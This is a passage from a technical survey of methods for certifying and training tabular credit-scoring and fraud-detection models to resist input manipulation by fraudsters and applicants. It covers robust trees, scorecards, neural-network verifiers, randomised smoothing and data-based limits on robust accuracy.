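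For stumps, the method can minimise the exact loss under attack instead of a bound on it. For deeper trees, Andriushchenko and Hein report a robust error of 12.5% on handwritten digits at ε = 0.3, so at least 87.5% of the images are safe. This is higher than the 78% above, even though ε is larger, but part of the difference may come from the verifier because the 78% is only a lower bound.

The method assumes continuous features, but banks' financial tables contain many categorical ones. Its worst-case running time also grows with the square of the number of training records, so ten times as many loans could take a hundred times as long.

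### Trees for an attacker with a budget

The cost-aware training that Kireev and colleagues designed works only for neural networks. Treant, the algorithm from Calzavara and colleagues' 2019 paper, does the job for trees. It describes the attacker with priced rewriting rules, the same kind that later appeared in work on verification, and looks for the tree $t$ that minimises

$$\sum_{(x,y)} \max_{z \in A(x)} \ell(t(z),y),$$

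where $A(x)$ contains every altered record the attacker can afford and $\ell$ is the loss on one record.

The paper's example has seven records with target values −2, −1, 0, 2, 2, 2 and 2. The first three fall to the left of a threshold, but the attacker can push the third across it. The loss is the squared error, and the figures without an attack are calculated from the same predictions.

| Tree | Left prediction | Right predictions | Loss without attack | Loss under attack |
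|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary split | −1 | 2 | 2.00 | 5.00 |
| Robust split | −1.5 | 1.6 | 3.39 | 3.70 |
| Right side split again | −1.5 | 1 and 2 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| Same split, with Treant's constraint | −1.5 | 1.5 and 2 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

The predictions on each side of the robust split are calculated on the assumption that the attacker will move the third record to the right. Splitting the right side again then increases the damage the attacker can do. The record would now get a prediction of 1 on the right, which is closer to its true value of 0, so the attacker does more damage by leaving it on the left. Treant prevents this by requiring that no new split make a different attack more damaging than the one already assumed. Calzavara and colleagues call this property attack invariance.

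Against the strongest attacker, they report an AUC roughly 10% to 20% higher than earlier methods on three public datasets. They also found the robust trees of Chen and colleagues even easier to evade than ensembles trained on altered records, whereas Chen and colleagues had reported that training on altered records did little for robustness. Both findings could be right, because the two teams used different attackers. The first team's attacker follows rules that each carry a cost, while Chen and colleagues limit the largest change an attacker can make. A bank would have to repeat the comparison with its own list of costs.

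Treant is slow because it runs a numerical solver for each split, as Vos and Verwer (2021) note in *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples*. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) also takes attackers' costs into account when training ensembles.

### Choosing all the splits together

All these methods are greedy, meaning they choose one split at a time and never revisit it. Suppose payments are fraudulent when a large amount comes from a new account or a small amount from an old one, and legitimate otherwise. If the four combinations are equally common, splitting on amount alone leaves half of each side fraudulent, and so does splitting on age alone. A greedy algorithm that requires each split to bring an immediate improvement therefore makes no split, and its accuracy stays at 50%. A tree that splits on amount and then on age classifies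 every payment correctly. It is also robust if the attacker's budget is too small to move any value across a threshold.

Optimal robust trees, described in Vos and Verwer's 2021 paper, avoid this problem by choosing all the splits together, but this takes more computing time. Finding the best tree is NP-complete even without an attacker, and Andriushchenko and Hein note that solvers can handle only moderate-sized problems. The approach therefore suits a lender that wants one small, readable tree better than a bank that uses hundreds of boosted trees.

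### Keeping thresholds apart so that checking is fast

Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, restrict the model to make verification easy. In a *large-spread* ensemble, any two thresholds on the same feature in different trees are more than 2ε apart:

$$|v - v'| > 2\varepsilon.$$

The earlier payment model breaks this condition when the attacker's budget exceeds 0.15 per field, because two of its trees split the amount at 0.5 and 0.8. The attacker can then move some payments into the lowest-valued leaf of either tree, but not both at once.

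When thresholds in different trees are more than 2ε apart, no feature value is within ε of thresholds in two trees. Attacks on different trees therefore change different features, so the attacker can combine them without conflict. To certify a record, the verifier finds the smallest change that makes each tree misclassify it, sorts these changes by size, and checks whether enough of them fit within the attacker's limit to change the majority vote.

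Suppose five trees all vote correctly. An attacker can fool three of them with changes of 0.004, 0.009 and 0.012, but can't fool the other two within the budget. If the largest change is limited to 0.010, the attacker can fool only two trees, so the majority is still correct and the record is certified. If the total change is limited instead, the attacker needs 0.025 to fool three trees. Both answers are exact, which is useful because total budgets are otherwise hard to handle for ensembles. The running time grows only slightly faster than the size of the ensemble.

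In preliminary experiments, Calzavara and colleagues found that any two trees from an ordinary forest violated the condition, because the trees reuse the same important thresholds. Their algorithm trains more trees than it needs, picks those that conflict least, and moves apart the thresholds that still conflict. It can also divide the features into groups and train a separate forest on each. The table gives results in per cent for 101 trees of depth up to 6, at the largest budget tested on each dataset. A result is given as a range where the verifier for ordinary forests ran out of time on some records.

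| Dataset | ε | Accuracy: ordinary | Accuracy: large-spread | Robust accuracy: ordinary | Robust accuracy: large-spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing images | 0.015 | 96 | 92 | 50–52 | 89 |
| Digit images | 0.015 | 99 | 99 | 62–72 | 94 |
| Malware | 0.015 | 98 | 88 | 78 | 88 |
| Web spam | 0.0006 | 94 | 85 | 81 | 82 |

Checking the whole digit test set took 129 seconds. The other verifier took more than six hours on the ordinary forest, with a limit of two minutes per record, and still left 168 records unresolved.

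The two security datasets are closer to a bank's problem, and the loss of accuracy on them is large. On web spam, the restriction lowers accuracy by nine percentage points and raises robust accuracy by one. A large-spread ensemble of only 25 trees does better on both measures, with 89% accuracy and 85% robust accuracy, probably because fewer trees have fewer thresholds to keep apart.

Financial tables may be harder still because they often have fewer features than these datasets, which have between 254 and 784. If stated income is scaled from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.05, at most ten trees could split on it, because their thresholds would have to be more than 0.1 apart. If the same limit applied to each of 30 features, a forest of 100 trees could use at most three features per tree on average. In principle, a bank could lift this spacing rule for fields that an attacker can't change, so that more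 trees could split on them.

*Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) extends the idea from majority-vote ensembles to boosted models such as those trained with LightGBM, which are closer to what banks use. It reports state-of-the-art accuracy and efficient verification on public datasets.

### Carrying an attack through to derived features

The methods described so far assume that the attacker changes the model's inputs directly. In card fraud, many inputs are summaries of past payments, such as the number of transactions on a card in the last 24 hours. When a fraudster changes one payment, the summaries change too. The Feedzai study, *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, builds these changes into the training of a LightGBM model. If spending on a card in the past hour totals $1,200, including a current payment of $100, cutting that payment to $50 lowers the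 total to $1,150. The method calculates such changes exactly where possible. When changing the time of a payment alters which other payments count towards a summary, it estimates the effect with look-up tables and regression models.

The researchers used data from a payment network. After computing the features, they kept about 34 million online and other card-not-present transactions, 1.2% of them fraudulent. They interviewed experts to set the attacker's costs on a scale of 0 to 100. Faking a location costs 4, changing the amount up to 26, and switching to a completely new card 49. Each round of training includes a search for the changes that most lower the fraud score, and the model then trains on the altered payments as well.

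Without an attack, the original model caught 58% of fraud at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Even random changes got past it in 20% to 80% of attempts, depending on the attacker's budget. Moderate attacks caused the 30% drops mentioned earlier, and the most aggressive attacks reduced the model to random guessing. Adversarial training prevented most of this damage, but it lowered the partial AUC on unaltered payments by 4% to 7%. This measure covers only false-alarm rates up to 1%, and the original model scored 0.42 on it, so the loss was roughly 0.02 to 0.03.

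A larger training budget didn't always help. The model trained with a budget of 30, too little for an attacker to change cards, held up better against small attacks than models trained with larger budgets. A bank that trains its model against the most powerful attackers may therefore lose some protection against weaker ones.

These results date from August 2023, and outsiders can't replicate them because the data are proprietary. Research on training robust trees has continued, for instance in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025). *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) retrained tree ensembles on phishing and network-security data after adding altered copies of records, equal in number to a quarter of the training set. Accuracy on unaltered records fell by only 0.001, but under the attack used in training, the retrained XGBoost model only matched an ordinary random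 forest on the phishing data.

Neither study's training produces a certificate, but a bank could run a verifier on the finished model if it knew how much an attacker could change each derived feature. Feedzai's attacker can set the amount from 2% to 500% of its original value, so the $100 payment above could become anything from $2 to $500, and the hourly total anything from $1,102 to $1,600. A certificate would have to cover both ranges, as with a loan amount and its instalment. The bank would need a separate check for a switch to a new card, because the hourly total would start again from the current payment.

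## Guarantees for scorecards, neural networks and other models

Tree ensembles are hard to certify because an attacker can exploit any reachable combination of leaves. A linear scorecard has no such combinations to search, and a single division gives its exact r*. Neural networks are much harder to certify than scorecards, and verifying them often means choosing between a loose bound and a long search.

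### Linear scorecards

A linear model multiplies each field by a weight and adds up the results:

$$s(x) = w \cdot x + b.$$

Logistic regression turns this score into a probability that rises with the score, so a cut-off on the probability is equivalent to a cut-off on the score. Subtracting the score cut-off from the constant $b$ lets the lender approve when $s(x)$ is above zero.

Moving field $i$ by $\delta_i$ changes the score by $w_i\delta_i$, whatever the other fields contain. If every field can move by up to ε, the attacker does best to move each one as far as possible in the helpful direction, which changes the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If the changes may only add up to ε, the attacker does best to spend the whole budget on the field with the largest absolute weight. Both totals have the form $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$, where $\|w\|_*$ is called the dual norm of the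 weights. The smallest change that brings the score to the cut-off is therefore

$$r^*(x) = \frac{|s(x)|}{\|w\|_*}.$$

This is exact as long as the fields have room to move that far.

Suppose a lender scales three fields from 0 to 1 and weights stated income by 3, the loan amount by −2 and the credit-bureau score by 5, with $b = -3.36$. The applicant from the earlier examples has an income of $76,000 (scaled to 0.38), wants to borrow $17,000 (0.34) and has a scaled bureau score of 0.5. The total is 1.14 − 0.68 + 2.50 − 3.36 = −0.40, so the lender declines the application.

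| Fields the applicant can change | r*, largest single change | r*, sum of changes |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.40 / 10 = 0.04 | 0.40 / 5 = 0.08 |
| Income and loan amount only | 0.40 / 5 = 0.08 | 0.40 / 3 = 0.13 |

Treating the bureau score as fixed removes its weight from the calculation and doubles the first radius. The applicant would then have to raise stated income by $16,000 and ask for $4,000 less, or raise stated income alone by about $26,700.

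Budgets in money work the same way if each field has a price per unit of change. The attacker spends the whole budget on the field that moves the score most per dollar. When changes have flat fees, such as the price of a forged payslip, the attacker has to choose which ones to buy, but ten such changes give only 1,024 combinations to check.

Many scorecards award points for bands, for example 20 points for an income between $60,000 and $80,000. The lender can find the most points an applicant could reach in each field and add them up, as with boosted stumps. This method fails if one field affects the score in two places. A higher stated income also lowers the debt-to-income ratio, so a lender that uses both has to calculate their joint effect.

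A model that is easy to certify isn't necessarily robust. Calzavara and colleagues also tested logistic regression against attackers whose rewriting rules each use up part of a limited budget. At the largest budget, its error rate on the income data rose from 15% to 23%, compared with 14% to 18% for a single decision tree. On a dataset of wine ratings, the error rate rose less for logistic regression (27% to 33%) than for the tree (23% to 38%), which the researchers attribute to logistic regression's more regular decision boundary.

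### Monotone models

Lenders often want a credit score that never falls when income rises and everything else stays the same. A model with this property is monotone in income. Boosted trees and neural networks can both be monotone, so lenders who require this property can still use models much more flexible than a linear scorecard.

If a model is monotone in every mutable field and each field has its own limits, the worst case is always the same corner of the box. The tester sets each field to whichever end of its range helps the attacker and runs the model once. The toy credit model with two trees is monotone because its total never falls as income rises or the loan shrinks. To certify the earlier budget of 0.03 per field, the tester only needs to score an application with an income of $82,000 and a loan of $15,500. The tester can find r* to within 0.001 in about ten evaluations by repeatedly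 halving the interval between a safe and an unsafe budget, even for an ensemble of hundreds of trees.

A total budget is harder to certify against, because the attacker has to divide it between the fields and no single corner is worst. The corner where every field moves by the full budget still gives a safe bound. If the model is monotone in only some mutable fields, the tester can fix those at their worst values and search over the rest.

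In credit, monotonicity makes certificates easy to compute, but it doesn't stop an applicant from gaining by overstating income. It does protect a model when attackers can move a field only in the direction that hurts them. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) describes two ways to build a robust detector. One is to use only features that are hard to modify, which is the same idea as hiding the mutable fields. The other is to use features that the attacker can only increase, with a model whose suspicion score never falls as they rise. A bank could treat the number of declined payments on a card this way, since a thief can increase it but not reduce it. However, if the count covers only the past 24 hours, the thief can wait until it drops.

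*Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (2021) verifies monotonicity over all possible inputs instead of around one record. It also proposes a property that prevents a sample detected with high confidence from evading the classifier through changes to cheap features alone. This property would fit the IEEE-CIS case, where the attacker could change device and email domain for 30 cents. The bank could still use those fields to judge doubtful payments, which it can't do if it hides them from the model.

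Researchers have also built neural networks with verified monotonicity. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) reports that such networks were about as accurate as ordinary ones on clean images and more accurate on attacked images. The monotonicity proof doesn't guarantee the gain under attack, which is an experimental result.

### Bounding a neural network layer by layer

A neuron in a typical network computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a function called ReLU, which returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Interval bound propagation starts with the range of each input, calculates a range for each neuron's output in the first layer, and uses those ranges as inputs to the next layer.

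A small fraud detector might have two inputs, the amount $a$ and the account age $g$, and two neurons, $h_1$ and $h_2$. It flags a payment if the final score is positive. In this example, a payment has amount 0.65 and account age 0.20, and the attacker can change each by up to 0.10.

| Quantity | Original payment | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount, $a$ | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
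| Account age, $g$ | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| $h_1 = \max(0,\, a - g)$ | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| $h_2 = \max(0,\, a + g - 0.5)$ | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Score, $2h_1 - h_2$ | 0.55 | −0.05 | 1.15 |

The lower bound on the score is negative, so the method can't certify the payment. But that bound combines the lowest $h_1$, which requires an amount of 0.55, with the highest $h_2$, which requires 0.75. No payment can have both amounts, just as no payment could reach some combinations of leaves in the tree model.

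Linear bound propagation avoids this by keeping track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. Both neurons are positive everywhere in the box, so the score is

$$2(a-g) - (a+g-0.5) = a - 3g + 0.5.$$

Its lowest value is 0.55 − 0.90 + 0.50 = 0.15, which certifies the payment. The interval method certifies this payment only for budgets below about 0.092, while the linear method certifies it up to the exact r* of 0.1375.

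The linear method is no longer exact when a neuron's weighted sum $z$ could be either negative or positive. If $z$ lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, the method replaces the bent ReLU function with straight lines above and below it. The upper line is

$$\max(0,z) \le \frac{u(z-l)}{u-l}.$$

The space between the lines makes the bound looser, and the error can grow from layer to layer. Branch and bound reduces this error by splitting the problem into cases, such as one where a neuron returns zero and one where it doesn't, and bounding each separately. Enough splitting makes the answer exact, but $k$ undecided neurons can lead to $2^k$ cases.

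Small neural networks can be certified even when each change uses up part of an attacker's budget. Calzavara and colleagues certified networks with one hidden layer of at most 12 neurons. On the income data with the largest budget, they proved that the error rate under attack was at most 25%, and the attacks they tried already produced 24%. The analysis took almost nine seconds per record, compared with less than half a second for logistic regression.

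### What verifiers can handle

Researchers compare verifiers for neural networks in a yearly competition, VNN-COMP. For each problem, a verifier must prove that a property holds or find an input that breaks it, within a time limit. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026 there were 13 tools and 3,373 problems in the main track (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

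The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound. It solved 3,164 of these problems (94%) on one rented machine with a graphics processor. A deliberately simple tool that tries an attack and then computes linear bounds, without branch and bound, solved 46%. A bank with a small network might therefore get many of its certificates from fairly basic software.

The organisers don't draw the problems at random, so the 94% doesn't predict the result for a bank's own model. Almost a third of the problems come from one benchmark of sentence classifiers with 30 inputs and a single hidden layer. These classifiers are closer in size to a credit model than the networks in most of the other benchmarks. None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe uses credit or fraud data.

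Networks trained for robustness can still be slow to verify. One benchmark covers six image classifiers, each tested on 10,000 images with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. For the hardest classifier, α,β-CROWN certified 60.3% of the images and ran out of time on 14.3%, so robust accuracy is between 60.3% and 74.6%.

Verifiers also make mistakes. In 2026 one tool gave 94 incorrect or unsupported answers and another gave 58, while α,β-CROWN gave one. Some of these may be faulty counterexamples, which are easy to check, rather than false proofs. Ladner and colleagues list independently checkable proofs of safety as a long-term goal. Rounding can also cause errors, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while the deployed model rounds at every step. A certificate for a record very close to the cut-off may therefore not hold for the running system.

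The competition's new format for stating problems can express linear rules between inputs, so a lender could use it to link an instalment to the loan amount. It can also express comparisons between two runs of the same network.

### Adding noise and taking a vote

Randomised smoothing needs only a model's outputs, so it works for trees, neural networks and models too complex for a verifier. The bank makes many copies of a record, adds random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and uses the most common output. This procedure is a new model, called the smoothed model.

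Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a tight guarantee for normally distributed noise. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise and at least a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies gets the winning answer, with $p$ above one half, then for a yes-or-no decision the smoothed model gives the same answer for every change smaller than

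$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

in straight-line distance (the $L_2$ norm). Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse.

The formula comes from asking how quickly an attacker could erode the majority. Altering the record by a distance $R$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by $R/\sigma$ standard deviations. In the worst case, the copies with the winning answer all lie on the side that the cloud is moving away from, and their share falls to

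$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - R/\sigma\right).$$

This reaches one half exactly when $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$.

Suppose a lender adds noise with σ = 0.1 to fields scaled from 0 to 1, and the model declines 9,000 of 10,000 noisy copies of an application. The true share could be slightly below 90%, so the lender uses a lower confidence limit, which is about 89% at 99.9% confidence. The certified radius is 0.1 × 1.23, or about 0.12. If all 10,000 copies gave the same answer, the radius would be only about 0.32, because a finite sample can't show that the true share is 100%.

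The guarantee is statistical, because the sample could by chance suggest too high a share. At 99.9% confidence, the procedure can give an invalid certificate up to one time in a thousand. The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed model, so it doesn't cover a bank's decisions if the bank computes the certificates but keeps using the original model. Using the smoothed model means running the original many times for each decision, which is a burden for a fraud detector that has to work in real time.

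The radius covers any attack whose changes add up to less than $R$, because the straight-line distance is never larger than the sum. If an attacker changes all 28 mutable fields by the same amount, a radius of 0.12 covers only about 0.023 per field. A bank can add noise only to the mutable fields, since the attacker can't change the others. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) also describes asymmetric versions of smoothing, which certify larger changes in some directions than in others.

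Categorical fields are a serious problem for this method. If a dataset records device type as columns of 0s and 1s, adding noise produces records that are, say, 0.9 of a phone and 0.2 of a laptop. Switching devices changes one column from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, a distance of about 1.41. The lender in the example can't certify distances above 0.32, so no certificate would cover a change of device.

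For ensembles of decision stumps, *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (2022) certifies predictions against attacks that change numerical fields within a set distance and also change a limited number of categorical fields. It calculates the vote shares exactly instead of sampling them, so the guarantee is deterministic. In tests on census income data and a credit dataset, when larger numerical changes were allowed, models that used both types of field had higher certified accuracy than models with numerical fields alone, even if the attacker could also change two of the seven or eight categorical fields. Dropping categorical fields because they are hard to certify can therefore make a model less robust.

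*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) extends joint certificates to other models. Its test on the same census data used a linear classifier. With no categorical changes allowed, certified accuracy was above 30% at a radius of 1.9 standardised units, but with two changes allowed, it fell to zero beyond a radius of 0.75. The researchers describe the test as a sanity check, and their main experiments use images and text.

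### When the attacker can change only a few fields

A limit on the number of changed fields ($L_0$) suits tabular data because it doesn't require a common scale for dollars, dates and device types. For a linear model, the tester calculates the most that changing each field could move the score in the attacker's favor, then adds the largest of these amounts, one for each change allowed. The applicant who was 0.40 short of approval could gain up to 1.86 by raising stated income to the top of its range, so that model's decision isn't robust to even a one-field change.

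Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of $\ell_0$ Adversarial Attacks*, build a model for this kind of attacker. Their method, feature partition aggregation, divides the fields into separate groups, trains one small model on each group and takes a majority vote. Each field belongs to only one group, so changing it can alter at most one vote. Apart from ties, the answer is safe against changes to

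$$\left\lfloor \frac{\text{votes for the winner} - \text{votes for the runner-up}}{2} \right\rfloor$$

fields. If 15 of 21 models call a payment fraudulent and 6 call it legitimate, the certificate covers any four fields. Four lost votes leave a majority of 11 to 10, and a fifth would reverse it.

The proof involves no sampling and works for any type of model, including boosted trees. It also covers an attacker who corrupts the same fields throughout the training data, which no other certificate here does. This could matter to a lender that buys data from several suppliers, because one dishonest supplier could alter a field in every record.

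Hammoudeh and Lowd tested boosted trees on house prices, with 352 features, and counted a prediction as correct if it was within 15% of the true price. When the median certificate covered one feature, accuracy was 84.6%. Raising the median to three features lowered accuracy to 65.5%. Certifying a prediction took less than a millisecond. A method based on random masking, which evaluates up to 100,000 masked copies of each record, took 0.38 seconds and reached a median of one feature with 67.2% accuracy. Part of the accuracy gap comes from the models, because random masking doesn't work with boosted trees and was tested with linear models instead.

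The method loses accuracy because the small models can't use interactions between fields in different groups. The loss may be greater for financial tables, which often have far fewer than 352 features. A bank could recover some of it by choosing the groups according to what an attacker can do. If the device, email domain and payment card all feed the same small model, an attacker who changes all three still alters only one vote. For the same reason, fields that change together, such as a loan amount and its instalment, belong in one group.

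### Foundation models, payment sequences and graphs

Tabular foundation models have recently done well on credit data, but the evidence on their robustness comes from attacks. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) attacked two of them, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, with the combined gradient and search attack used in TabularBench. Under attack, the models identified only 8.5% and 10.2% of defaults on Lending Club loans, compared with 52.6% for the most robust specialised network. Replacing some of the labelled records that one model uses as context with attacked versions raised its result from 9.9% to 41.2%, but this defence provides no certificate.

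Attackers can also target the context. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compared TabPFN with XGBoost on 49 datasets under eight manipulations, some of which poison the data. TabPFN had the higher average score under all eight, but it also scored higher without any manipulation. Under one poisoning attack, TabPFN's average score fell by 0.026 and XGBoost's by 0.046. Under one distortion of the features, TabPFN's fell by 0.044 and XGBoost's by 0.032. These averages don't guarantee anything about an individual applicant.

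Randomised smoothing could in principle certify a foundation model's answers about numerical fields, as long as the context stays the same. Bound propagation looks much less practical because these models are large transformers, networks in which each part of the input can influence how the others are processed. The 2026 competition's benchmark for image transformers uses networks with only two or three layers, simplified because transformers are so difficult to verify.

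Some fraud detectors read a customer's payments as a sequence. Several verifiers support the types of network these detectors might use, but a proof about changed amounts in a fixed list of payments doesn't cover a fraudster who inserts a small, harmless-looking payment between two large ones. The bank would need an attack budget that covers inserted payments as well as altered ones, and a separate proof for each possible sequence length.

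Other detectors use graphs that link accounts by shared devices, addresses or transfers. An attacker can add a link to such a graph by sending money to a trusted account, without changing any field in the original record. NNV, a verifier in the 2026 competition, has a version that its developers say can handle graph neural networks. A fraud detector's certificate would have to cover new accounts and links as well as changes to existing data, and no benchmark described in the competition report tests this.

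### How the guarantees compare

The table covers changes to a record after training, except where it mentions training data. "Exact" means that the method, if it finishes, either finds r* or determines whether each record is robust at a given budget.

| Model family | Type of guarantee | Budgets covered | Cost per record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model or banded scorecard | Exact | Limits per field, total change, number of fields | A few sums |
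| Monotone model of any type | Exact | Limits per field; safe bound for a total | One evaluation per budget |
| Single decision tree | Exact | Limits per field, total change or cost | Proportional to the size of the tree |
| Tree ensemble, exact solver | Exact | Mainly limits per field | Under a second to more than an hour |
| Tree ensemble, fast bound | Safe lower bound on r* | Mainly limits per field | A few seconds or less |
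| Large-spread forest | Exact | Largest single change or total change | Slightly more than proportional to the size of the forest |
| Neural network, bound propagation | Safe lower bound on r* | Mainly limits per field | A few passes through the network |
| Neural network, branch and bound | Exact | Limits per field, with linear rules in some tools | Seconds to more than 1,000 seconds |
| Any model with randomised smoothing | Statistical lower bound for the smoothed model | Straight-line distance; number of categorical fields in hybrid versions | Often thousands of evaluations |
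| Vote of models on separate fields | Safe lower bound | Number of fields, including in training data | One evaluation per small model |
| Tabular foundation model | Attack results only in Djilani and colleagues; smoothing possible in principle | Numerical distance, if smoothed | Many evaluations, if smoothed |
| Payment-sequence or graph model | Depends on the architecture; no fraud benchmark in VNN-COMP 2026 | Must include inserted payments or links | Not established for fraud detection |

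## How class separation in the data limits any guarantee

A certificate describes one model, but the data limit how robust any model can be. If a fraudster and an honest customer can alter their payments until the two records look the same, no model can classify both correctly under attack. Faster verifiers and better training can't remove this limit, but a bank can calculate it from its labelled records before it trains a model.

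### Counting the unavoidable errors

The following eight payments have a single feature, scaled from 0 to 1.

| Label | Values |
|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 0.10, 0.40, 0.62, 0.90 |
| Legitimate | 0.25, 0.45, 0.60, 0.75 |

Suppose anyone can change their payment's value by up to ε = 0.03. The fraud at 0.40 can rise to 0.43 and the legitimate payment at 0.45 can fall to 0.42, so both could reach the model as 0.425. The model gives only one answer for 0.425, which is wrong for one of the two payments. Any two records with different labels conflict in this way if they are at most 2ε apart, because each can move half the distance. The payments at 0.60 and 0.62 also conflict. The two pairs have no payment in common, so no model can be robustly correct on more than 6 of the 8 payments.

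With ε = 0.08, payments of opposite classes conflict if they are up to 0.16 apart. These conflicts link 0.10, 0.25, 0.40 and 0.45 in one chain and 0.60, 0.62, 0.75 and 0.90 in another. Each chain splits into two separate pairs, and a model can get at most one payment in each pair right under attack, so the limit falls to 4 of 8. A model that flags every payment also gets four right, so no model that uses the feature can beat one that ignores it against this attacker.

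For a larger dataset, the tester draws a graph in which each record is a point and each conflict is a line between two points. A matching is a set of lines in which no two share a point. Any model makes at least one error for each line in a matching, so the number of lines in the largest matching is the least number of errors any model can make.

Some model also achieves this number. By König's theorem, when lines run only between two classes, the tester can remove every conflict by deleting as many points as the largest matching has lines. No two remaining records of different classes can then be altered into the same record, so a model can give every altered version of a remaining record, within the budget, that record's label. With ε = 0.08, deleting the points at 0.25, 0.40, 0.62 and 0.75 leaves frauds at 0.10 and 0.90 and legitimate payments at 0.45 and 0.60. A model that flags values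 below 0.30 and above 0.75 classifies these four correctly under every allowed change.

In *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, Vos and Verwer prove that this bound holds for any model. They note that *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (2017) had already used matching to train robust nearest-neighbour classifiers.

The calculation is much easier than exact certification of a tree ensemble. FraudBench's Lending Club test set has about 5,400 defaults and 21,400 repaid loans, so there are roughly 115 million pairs to compare. The Hopcroft–Karp algorithm then finds the largest matching in time proportional to the number of conflicts times the square root of the number of records (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2019, *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*).

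Class separation in the data sets a ceiling on robust accuracy, and therefore on certified accuracy. If a bank certifies 55% of its test records and the ceiling for those records is 60%, a better model or verifier can add at most five percentage points. If the ceiling is 95%, there is much more room for improvement, though the bank may not be able to reach the ceiling. Vos and Verwer found that the best possible trees of depth 1 or 2 sometimes reached the ceiling on their training data. In *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) found that neural networks that distinguish two types of image fell short of the ceiling, and that the gap widened as the attacker's budget grew.

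The ceiling also shows when a budget is too large to be informative. At ε = 0.1, Vos and Verwer found no conflicts in one dataset, while in another no model could beat always predicting the more common class. They suggest choosing test budgets between these extremes. This allows a fair comparison of algorithms, but a bank must base its budget on what its attackers can do, even if the resulting ceiling is low.

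### The same limit for a whole population

Bhagoji and colleagues extend the argument from a list of records to a probability distribution. They pair the two classes with each other as cheaply as possible. A pair costs 0 if an attacker could make its two records identical and 1 otherwise. If $C$ is the lowest possible average cost and the classes are equally common, the lowest error rate that any classifier can achieve under attack is

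$$\frac{1 - C}{2}.$$

In the example with ε = 0.03, two of the four frauds have a conflicting legitimate partner, so $C$ is 0.5 and the lowest possible error rate is 25%, or two payments in eight. With ε = 0.08, every fraud has such a partner, so $C$ is 0 and the error rate is at least 50%.

For some simple distributions, Bhagoji and colleagues can also identify the best classifier, and it changes with the budget. Suppose a detector uses 11 independent features, each with a bell-shaped distribution and a standard deviation of 1 within each class. For one strong feature, the class averages are +1 for fraud and −1 for legitimate payments. For the other ten, they are +0.2 and −0.2. An attacker who can move every feature by 0.2 can make the two classes look identical on all ten weak features. The formulas in the paper then give these error rates:

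| Linear model | Error without attack | Error under attack (ε = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Best without attack (all 11 features) | 12% | 25% |
| Best under attack (strong feature only) | 16% | 21% |

The weak features improve accuracy on unaltered payments but reduce it under attack. A bank with data like these therefore has to give up some accuracy on unaltered payments to get the most robust model.

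With three or more classes, such as loans that borrowers repay on time, late or never, conflicts between pairs are no longer enough to find the exact limit. Suppose three records have three different labels and the attacker can make any two of them identical. If the attacker can't make all three identical, a model that answers partly at random can be right half the time on each, an average of 1.5 correct answers out of three. If the attacker can, the average is at most 1. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (2023) therefore uses conflicts among larger groups as well as pairs, and finds the exact limit by linear programming.

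### When only fraudsters alter records

The calculations so far let honest customers alter their payments to look fraudulent, which few would want to do. They can instead assume that only one class, here the fraudsters, makes changes, as in Vos and Verwer's GROOT algorithm (*Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*).

If only fraudsters alter their payments, a fraudster has to cover the whole distance to a legitimate payment, so conflicts arise at distances of up to ε instead of 2ε. With ε = 0.03, only the pair 0.60 and 0.62 still conflicts. With ε = 0.08, the pair 0.40 and 0.45 also conflicts.

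| Budget ε | Limit if both sides alter records | Limit if only fraudsters do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| 0.08 | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

At ε = 0.08, the two-sided calculation suggests dropping the feature, but the one-sided calculation shows that a model could still use it to classify six payments correctly.

One-sided conflicts are also easier to check. For two-sided attacks, the tester has to know whether both records could be changed into the same feasible record. In a one-sided attack, that shared record is a legitimate payment that really happened, so the tester only has to check whether the fraudster could afford to copy the features of it that the model uses. Budgets in money can be used directly in this check. A fraud $x$ conflicts with a legitimate payment $y$ if $c(x,y) \le \varepsilon(x)$, where $\varepsilon(x)$ is the most that this fraudster would spend.

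Loan applicants who would repay may exaggerate their income, as may those who would default. If every applicant can raise stated income by up to ε but nobody lowers it, a repayer and a defaulter can state the same income, and so conflict on that field, only if their actual incomes differ by at most ε, because the applicant with the lower income has to make up the whole difference.

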